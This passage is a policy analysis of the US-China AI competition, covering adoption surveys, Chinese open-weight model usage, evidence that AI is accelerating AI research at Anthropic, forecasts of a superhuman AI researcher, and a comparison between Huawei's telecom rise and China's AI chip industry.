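Most of this evidence dates from 2013 to 2020, before modern chatbots, and using a chatbot takes much less preparation than rebuilding a company's software. Chen responds that China now has institutions for spreading AI. The central government sets goals, local governments turn them into projects, state funds invest, and large manufacturers become the first real customers for new products. In December 2025, eight ministries published targets for using AI in individual production processes in industries such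 as steel, textiles and shipbuilding.

Chen describes how diffusion could happen, but gives less evidence that it has. He says a few rich cities have the overwhelming majority of China's AI companies and investment. Ding's test is whether the technology reaches small businesses in a poor inland province such as Qinghai, and the concentration in rich cities suggests it may not. But according to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), China may already be years ahead in deployment.

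Surveys don't settle the matter. CSIS compares three:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even in the first survey, slightly more American organisations had fully put AI into practice. Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in America, but China Money Network reports more than 700 million in China, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. CSIS also finds that Chinese companies still use the cloud relatively little, so one of Ding's older points seems to hold. On this evidence China has no general lead in adoption, though it probably leads in factories.

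### Who uses Chinese open-weight models

China's lead in open-weight models is clearer abroad. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. In February 2026, 70 percent of the new models that developers made by adapting an open model were based on a Chinese one. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months.

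Downloads exaggerate how much people use Chinese frontier models. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads. About three-quarters of all downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on a single chip. Automated tests inflate the count by downloading the same model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of people from one download counts only once. Two large open models from American companies, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the adoption Lambert and Brand would expect for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 had far less than they would expect.

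Researchers rely on Chinese models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers about language models and found that, among those that used only one family of models, Chinese families accounted for 60.5 percent of open-weight use, and Qwen alone accounted for nearly half. Researchers find faults in Qwen and publish ways to improve it, and Chinese developers can learn from this work. American companies can read the same papers, but the methods will often suit Qwen best.

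Publishing a model's weights also lets users run it on their own chips instead of the Chinese developer's. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and an American company can run such a model on Nvidia hardware that Alibaba couldn't buy. But Alibaba may earn nothing from this, and it gets no extra computing power for training its next model.

This arrangement may not last. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Foreign customers would then have to use them on computers owned or rented by the Chinese developers, who already have too few.

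## Whether there is time to catch up

China may one day make as many advanced AI chips as the United States and its allies, but probably not before the 2030s. That would be soon enough to catch up if AI keeps improving gradually, but it could be too late if AI takes over most AI research in the next few years, because the company with the best models would then also have the best researchers. In November 2026 a leading group of forecasters concluded that AI would probably take over most AI research in 2027.

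### How AI could speed up AI research

Researchers improve AI by thinking of a change to a model's design or training, writing code to try it, and running the experiment on their chips. The changes that work let them build a better model with the same computing power. AI can now do part of this work, which creates a feedback loop:

1. A company uses some of its chips to run many copies of its best model as researchers.
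2. The copies and the human staff together find improvements faster than the staff could alone.
3. The next model is a better researcher. If it also needs less computing power, the same chips can run more copies of it.
4. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and so for more copies and more experiments.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the compute for experiments. Suppose an improvement halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, so the company can run twice as many. With the same chips for experiments, research goes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The loop then speeds up if the next improvement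 of that size takes less than 1.46 times as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

The same formula suggests that automation would make China's chip shortage a bigger handicap. If two companies have equally good human researchers but one has a fifth of the other's chips, that company progresses about half as fast. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers also depends on chips, and the company progresses only a fifth as fast. China's engineers, who do the most to make up for its lack of chips today, would then matter much less.

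### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind an American one, and the length of task that each company's models can complete doubles every four months. The American model can then complete tasks 2.8 times as long. Now suppose the American company's progress doubles in speed. A year later, the gap depends on when the Chinese company speeds up as well:

| When the Chinese company also doubles its speed | Lag after a year | Length of the American model's tasks relative to the Chinese model's |
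|---|---|---|
| at the same time | 3 months | 2.8 times |
| six months later, when its models are as good as the American ones were at the start | 6 months | 8 times |
| never | 9 months | 23 times |

If better models cause the speed-up, it is natural to assume that the follower's comes six months after the leader's. The usual comparisons, which measure the lag in months, would then show no change, but the gap in ability would grow from 2.8-fold to eightfold. If both companies later doubled their speed again, still six months apart, the gap would reach 64-fold. These numbers leave out copying, which would shrink the gap.

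### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied employee surveys, test results for released and unreleased models, and records of training compute and staffing.

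METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

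The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than other work.

Readers also can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted it, explaining that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they also cover METR's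 analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw the redacted evidence but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR has some independence from the companies it assesses. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from these companies, though they give it access to their models and free usage. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

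Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the company's overall progress. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If each normally contributes half, and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. She also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, she thinks the labour needed may have risen to about ten times as much.

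Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. By a less subjective measure, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, but says others at METR disagree. His inference also depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old.

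### Other explanations for the speed-up

A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out the chips used for experiments. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 1.7, and half is 1.4. A smaller contribution from AI would make a runaway lead less likely, but it wouldn't help China much, because the rest of the acceleration would come from chips that Chinese companies can't easily buy.

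*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, gave an explanation in November 2026 that is more favorable to China. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. AI agents weren't good enough then to have caused this. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, so the company may just have got the same one-time gain a year later. Chinese developers could get that gain by using the same method, and DeepSeek's R1 shows that they learned it quickly.

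This explanation fits both the lower estimate of 1.4 times, which includes other companies' models, and METR's view that AI was not the main cause in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the internal evidence, thought AI was the main cause by October 2026. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased ones indicate a speed-up of about 1.9 times. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public evidence doesn't establish by how much.

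### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply after reading METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, all the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

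| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| extend the growth in AI's effect on research for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| run the group's full model, keeping only cases where AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

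The methods agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence, most of it from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of these dates are too early. The full model also gives a later date when the forecasters require it to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the model settings that predicted the fastest progress gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that the group now thinks happened by November.

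The group had previously expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they revised to about 75 percent in July. The forecast for 2027 is therefore worth taking seriously, but a delay of two or three years would not be very surprising.

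### What could limit the American lead

Hardware will limit how fast even automated research can go. AI can write an experiment in minutes, but a company still needs chips to run it, and training a large model can take weeks. New chips take months to make, and new factories take years to build. These limits also apply to Chinese companies, which have fewer chips, so they slow American companies without giving Chinese ones an advantage. They help China mainly if extra research starts to bring much smaller gains, which would give Chinese companies time to close the gap by copying.

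Copying could also stop the lead from growing without limit. The AI Futures Project thinks all the large companies in both countries are within a year of each other because they constantly take each other's ideas. They learn from published papers, from talking to a rival's model and from hiring a rival's staff. Governments could try to stop this by moving researchers to a military base and banning their phones, but many of them would quit. The group doesn't expect the leaks to end by 2028.

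In the earlier example, Chinese developers working alone were half as fast as American ones, and copying held the gap at three months. If AI doubled the American pace and nothing else changed, the gap would settle at nine months of progress at the old pace, which American companies would cover in four and a half months at the new pace. Copying would therefore still keep China within reach, unless the American pace kept rising.

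American companies could make copying harder by keeping their best models to themselves. They would have more reason to do so if those models were more valuable for doing research than for selling. If progress were twice as fast, a delay as long as the one between Mythos Preview and its public equivalent would hide twice as much progress.

China could also steal AI advances it can't copy. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself. That could immediately erase the American lead, but China would still need chips to run the model. If AI did all the research, the formula above implies that a Chinese company with a fifth of the leader's chips would need six months after the theft to make the progress the leader made in the first five weeks. It would have to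 keep stealing to stay level. A single national project with half as many chips as the leader would do much better.

A war over Taiwan could remove the American advantage in chips, since TSMC makes most of the best chips there. A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay on why America wins objected that the essay omits this possibility.

### A deliberate American slowdown

American companies could also choose to give up some of their lead. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. Chan and Huamani point out that METR was then midway through the study that found Anthropic had sped up. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher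 reliably do what people want, and that letting it improve itself would be extremely dangerous.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on whether China slows down too. In the same example, with a gap of three months, Chinese developers would catch up in a little over four months if only American companies stopped completely. If American companies only halved their pace, the gap would shrink towards zero but Chinese developers would not pass them. A larger lead would make slowing down less risky for the United States, so people who want a pause also have a reason to support export controls.

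### China's chance after 2030

The argument for China is much stronger if AI doesn't take over research until the 2030s. By then China may have its own EUV machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030, and American companies may be short of electricity. The AI Futures Project says energy won't hold American companies back much in 2027 or 2028, because they need chips before they need power for them. But it says this is true only if AI advances as fast as it expects, and that a later takeoff would favour China.

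If China does solve its chipmaking problems, America's existing chips won't preserve its lead for long. If each country's output of computing power doubles every year, three-quarters of all the computing power it has ever made comes from the latest two years. So if China matched American production in 2033 and kept up, it would have most of America's total by the end of 2034, however far behind it had been in 2028. China could also connect its chips to power faster than America could.

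If China fails to master EUV, a longer race would favour the United States, because Chinese chips would use more and more power relative to the best foreign ones until even China's electricity supply couldn't make up the difference. AI progress may also affect the pace of Chinese chipmaking, since an AI that is very good at research could help Chinese engineers build an EUV machine. It could also help ASML and TSMC stay ahead.

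Forecasts of a lasting American lead and of a Chinese lead can therefore both be right, because they apply to different dates for AI taking over most AI research. If that happens in 2027 or 2028, Huawei will still be making a few percent of Nvidia's output at best, and China's main hope will be to copy or steal American models. If it happens in 2035, China could have advanced chips, plenty of power and years of practice in using both. The outcome is hardest to predict if it happens around 2030, because China might have a working EUV machine but few chips made with it. METR's findings make the earlier dates more likely than they seemed in the summer of 2026, and so improve America's chances.

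## Where the Huawei comparison holds and where it breaks

Huawei took 12 years to catch up with Ericsson, which had been 15 times its size. If Huawei gained on Nvidia at the same pace, it would match Nvidia's output of computing power around 2040, but for now forecasters expect it to fall further behind. Huawei's rise is a better guide to how cheap Chinese AI models could spread around the world than to how China could make enough chips. This is mainly because Huawei could buy the best foreign parts as it grew, and Chinese chipmakers can't.

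### Seven conditions

| Condition | Huawei in telecoms | Chinese AI chips | Chinese AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected home market | weakly at first, strongly from about 2008 | yes | mostly, because of censorship |
| Patient state credit | yes, mainly loans to customers | yes, for factories and tools | some, beside a lot of private money |
| Foreign components and machines | yes, until 2019–2020 | not EUV machines or, legally, HBM | partly, through licensed, rented and smuggled chips |
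| Weak or complacent rivals | yes, after the crash of 2000–2002 | no | no |
| Shared technical standards | yes | no, though Huawei is working on it | nearly, since customers can switch easily |
| Generations about ten years long | yes | no, a year or two | no, a few months |
| Low price | yes, about 30% below rivals | no | yes |

In *America Lost the 5G Race*, Krejsa, Costello and Benich (2026) argue that AI will follow the same course as telecoms. Krejsa worked on technology security in the Biden administration, and Costello did so under Trump. They say American companies relied on their technical superiority while much of Asia, Africa and Latin America bought "good enough, cheap enough" Chinese equipment. By the time Washington issued warnings, operators had already installed it. They see the same pattern in Chinese open models, though they grant that AI needs a wider range of inputs and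 that consumers have more influence over the market. Their argument is about who supplies the world, so it mostly concerns the last column of the table.

**Home market.** The comparison holds best here. Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before export controls. The brokerage Bernstein puts its share at about 40 percent in 2025 and expects it to fall to 8 percent in 2026, with Huawei rising to about 50 percent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Bernstein also puts Huawei's 2025 share at about 40 percent, roughly twice what other figures imply, so the trend is more certain than the exact shares. Beijing closely controls how much it protects the market from foreign chips. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July that companies would have to state how many H200s they wanted and why,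 and that the total might stay below 200,000.

But China is a smaller part of this market than it was of telecoms. It bought about 40 percent of the world's 4G equipment, whereas leading Chinese companies will account for only about 15 percent of the combined capital spending of Chinese and American technology giants in 2026, based on Moody's forecasts. A supplier that won every order in China would still have much less revenue to spend on research than one that won every order in America. Huawei also isn't getting the orders it would learn the most from. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic chips have passed half of the Chinese market while Nvidia still leads in training the best models.

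**State credit.** The loans that helped Huawei most went to its foreign customers. In 2004 China Development Bank opened a $10 billion credit line to finance them, and the Export-Import Bank of China added $600 million, according to Joo and colleagues. A Chinese bank could similarly lend a foreign government the money for a data centre using Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company had installed a large cluster of AI chips in a data centre it owned abroad.

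Domestic funding is not the problem either. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) report in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Moonshot's latest funding round grew to $3.5 billion in mid-2026, and that shares in the memory maker CXMT rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading.

From 2000 Huawei formed research alliances with Texas Instruments, Intel, Motorola and others, and IBM helped it reorganise its product development and supply chain management. Its AI chips also began with foreign help, but that help can't last. In 2024 Huawei used a shell company to get about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory that should run out in 2026. Access to chips abroad is narrowing too. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come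 from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

**Standards.** Because telecom suppliers share standards, an operator moving from 3G to 4G could consider Huawei as easily as Ericsson. CUDA belongs to Nvidia alone, and developers have written years of software for it. Huawei is trying to make it easier for them to switch. Programs written for Nvidia's chips didn't fit the style of code that Huawei's earlier chips ran, so the 950 uses some of its scarce silicon to support the same style as CUDA. Huawei has also published much of its software and made it work with PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models.

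Models are easier to swap than chips, because a customer can send the same text to a different model. This makes it easier for Chinese developers to win customers but also to lose them, so a customer who has downloaded a model is much less tied to its developer than one who has built a network of base stations is to the supplier.

### Are the Americans as weak as Lucent was?

Huawei went abroad just as its rivals' customers cut their spending. Telecom investment in richer countries fell from $241 billion in 2000 to $150 billion in 2002, while demand in China kept growing. Nortel, Lucent and Ericsson each lost more than half of their telecom equipment sales.

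A similar crash could happen in AI if investors decided that companies would never earn back what they are spending on it. On Moody's forecasts for 2026, American companies will outspend Chinese ones by 5.6 to one. If American spending fell by 40 percent, about as much as telecom investment did in the crash that ruined Lucent, and Chinese spending held steady, the ratio would still be about 3.4 to one. American spending would have to fall further than that for the two to be level.

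The charge of complacency is also hard to support. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. Jensen Huang has warned that if America stays out of China, "Huawei has got everybody else covered," according to Tom's Hardware. He was arguing for permission to sell there, but his warning shows that Nvidia is at least aware of Huawei as a rival.

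Rubin and colleagues name AI among the industries that America could lose as it lost telecom equipment. But the thin margins and slow returns that kept American companies out of telecom equipment have not kept private money out of frontier models. Rubin and colleagues' warning fits open models better, because a company that gives its model away earns little from it. Krejsa and colleagues say that serious American investment in cheap, open models is missing.

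AI's short product generations also give a follower less time than Huawei had. Huawei could see 4G and 5G coming, spend years preparing, and compete for orders when operators replaced their equipment. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, and a frontier model can lose its lead in months. A follower therefore gets more chances, but each is brief. A government's willingness to wait ten years for a return also helps less when a project succeeds or fails in two.

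### Cheap models, expensive chips

China's AI models and chips differ most on price. Chinese models win customers because they are cheap. Huawei's chips also cost less than Nvidia's, but they do so much less that they are poor value for most work. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and Huawei would have to cut the 950DT's price to about $6,000 to match it.

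Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in running finished models than in training them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that an Nvidia GB300 generates about three times as much text as a Huawei 950DT, so Huawei's customers get 60 to 70 percent as much text per dollar. For training, they put the difference at eight to ten times, or 20 to 25 percent as much training per dollar. Telecom operators chose Huawei because it offered similar equipment for less, whereas Chinese companies buy its Ascend chips mainly because they can't get enough of anything better.

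### How long parity would take

Suppose the leader's output is *G* times the follower's, and the follower's annual growth factor is *r* times the leader's. For example, if Nvidia doubles its output each year and Huawei triples its output, *r* is 1.5. After *t* years, the leader's output is *G*/*r*^*t* times the follower's, so the follower catches up when *t* = ln(*G*)/ln(*r*).

In 2000 Ericsson had revenue of $29.26 billion and Huawei $1.93 billion, about a fifteenfold gap. Huawei closed it in 2012, so *r* was the twelfth root of 15.2, or about 1.25. Some of that came from phones, which Ericsson spun off in 2001 and which made up 22 percent of Huawei's sales by 2012. Without phones on either side, *r* was about 1.2. Applied to Nvidia's 26-fold lead over Huawei in computing power produced in 2026, these rates give:

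| *r* | Basis | Years to parity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a very fast follower, for illustration | 4.7 | 2031 |
| 1.3 | a slower one, for illustration | 12 | 2038 |
| 1.25 | Huawei against Ericsson | 14 | 2040 |
| 1.2 | the same without phones | 18 | 2044 |
| below 1 | McGuire's forecast for 2025–2027 | never | – |

An *r* of 1.25 would be far harder for Huawei to achieve against Nvidia than it was against Ericsson. Between 2000 and 2013, Huawei's revenue grew by about 26 percent a year and Ericsson's by only 1.5 percent. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output of computing power to grow about 2.1-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, so Huawei's would need to grow 2.6-fold a year to gain on Nvidia at the rate it gained on Ericsson. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei's output falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, which puts *r* at about 0.6.

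Huawei is gaining by one measure, which counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects the gap on that measure to shrink from about 200-fold in 2026 to about 100-fold in 2028, an *r* of 1.4. At that pace Huawei would catch up in about 2041.

But *r* is unlikely to stay at 1.4, because growth is easiest from a very small base. SemiAnalysis expects the number of HBM wafers CXMT starts each month to grow sixfold during 2026, but only about 1.8-fold in each of the next two years. In telecoms too, Huawei gained fastest in markets where it had hardly sold anything.

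Sudden changes could also move *r* in either direction. A working Chinese EUV machine would raise it, perhaps by a lot, and so would a slump in American spending. Nvidia's growth matters as much as Huawei's. In Epoch AI's generous case for 2030, Huawei is about seven times behind if Nvidia's output stops growing in 2028. If Nvidia instead doubled its output in each of the following two years, the gap would be 22- to 33-fold, about what it is today.

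Huawei's history offers an early sign to look for. Huawei passed Ericsson in yearly filings at the US patent office in 2007 and at the European one in 2008, four or five years before passing it in revenue. The equivalent in AI would be an Ascend chip about as good as Nvidia's best. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, so parity in output before the mid-2030s would be surprising. China could still build an excellent model before then by giving one developer a large share of its chips.

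### Which company is AI's Huawei?

People who compare AI to telecoms often leave open which company they have in mind, and the forecast depends on it.

DeepSeek looks most like the young Huawei. It is private, has very good engineers, and undercuts foreign rivals on price. But it depends on other companies for chips, which it needs most. According to a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had an allotment of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider that ratio fair for running models, but estimate that in training the same chips would do the work of only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

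AI's Huawei could also be a company that few people are watching. Beijing's first champion in telecoms was Great Dragon, and it failed. In 2026 Meituan, a local-services company, trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan didn't name the chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B or a similar chip.

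LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 10²⁵ operations for training, almost twice Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run took about 33 days. So Chinese developers can train a very large model without American chips. But LongCat performed on par with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in outside tests, well below the frontier.

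They also estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a project needs, because developers first have to test designs and data. If every experiment takes ten times as long, a team will try fewer ideas, which probably slows its progress more than the wait for the final run does.

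Huawei itself is the obvious candidate, but its job is harder than it was in telecoms, where it designed and sold equipment and left the most difficult manufacturing to TSMC. Now it also has to help develop the machines that make the chips. Phenomenal World reports that Huawei's research centres in Shanghai and Shenzhen are working on a replacement for ASML's EUV machines.

The best counterpart is therefore the whole Chinese chip chain, with Huawei organising it. This makes success less likely, because every part of the chain has to work. If lithography, processor yields, memory, packaging and software each had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching the foreign standard by some date, the chance of all five doing so would be only 33 percent. The actual figure would be somewhat higher, because Huawei's engineers work on most of the five and their chances are therefore linked.

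Other Chinese chip designers help less than one might expect from the number of chips they ship. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. These chips use different software and connections from Huawei's Ascend chips, so a developer can't easily combine them with Ascends to train one model. They can run experiments and handle customers' requests, which frees Ascends for training.

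### Underrated, then cut off

Two lessons from Huawei's history seem to contradict each other. Its rivals and the American government underrated it for years, which suggests that people shouldn't be quick to dismiss Chinese AI. But after Washington cut off its chips, Huawei lost more than a quarter of its revenue in a single year, which suggests that export controls work.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* warns against underrating China and quotes Gerard DiPippo's advice that Western policymakers shouldn't believe it is "down and out." ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) goes further, arguing that Huawei is now more innovative than before the sanctions and that the sanctions often hurt American competitiveness more than China's. ITIF is right that Washington failed to destroy Huawei. But the company needed about five years just to regain its old revenue,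 and Nvidia kept advancing during that time.

The two lessons are compatible because they concern different skills. Huawei's rivals underrated its ability to design good equipment and sell it cheaply while it could still buy foreign parts. The sanctions mainly hurt its phones, which needed the newest chips every year.

AI chips are much more like phones than like base stations, because buyers want the newest generation, which takes an advanced factory to make. If AI chips follow the same course as Huawei's phones, Huawei will recover at home first. Its phones were back in first place in China five years after it lost access to TSMC, but their chips are still much less efficient than the best foreign ones. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are already well into a similar recovery at home, with perhaps half of the Chinese market, but they show no sign of leading anywhere else.

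Washington also acted earlier on AI chips than on Huawei's networks, restricting the chips and the tools for making them while China's output was still tiny. When it acted against Huawei, the company already had 28 percent of the world market and operators everywhere were using its equipment. Action against Chinese models may already be as late as it was with 5G, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.
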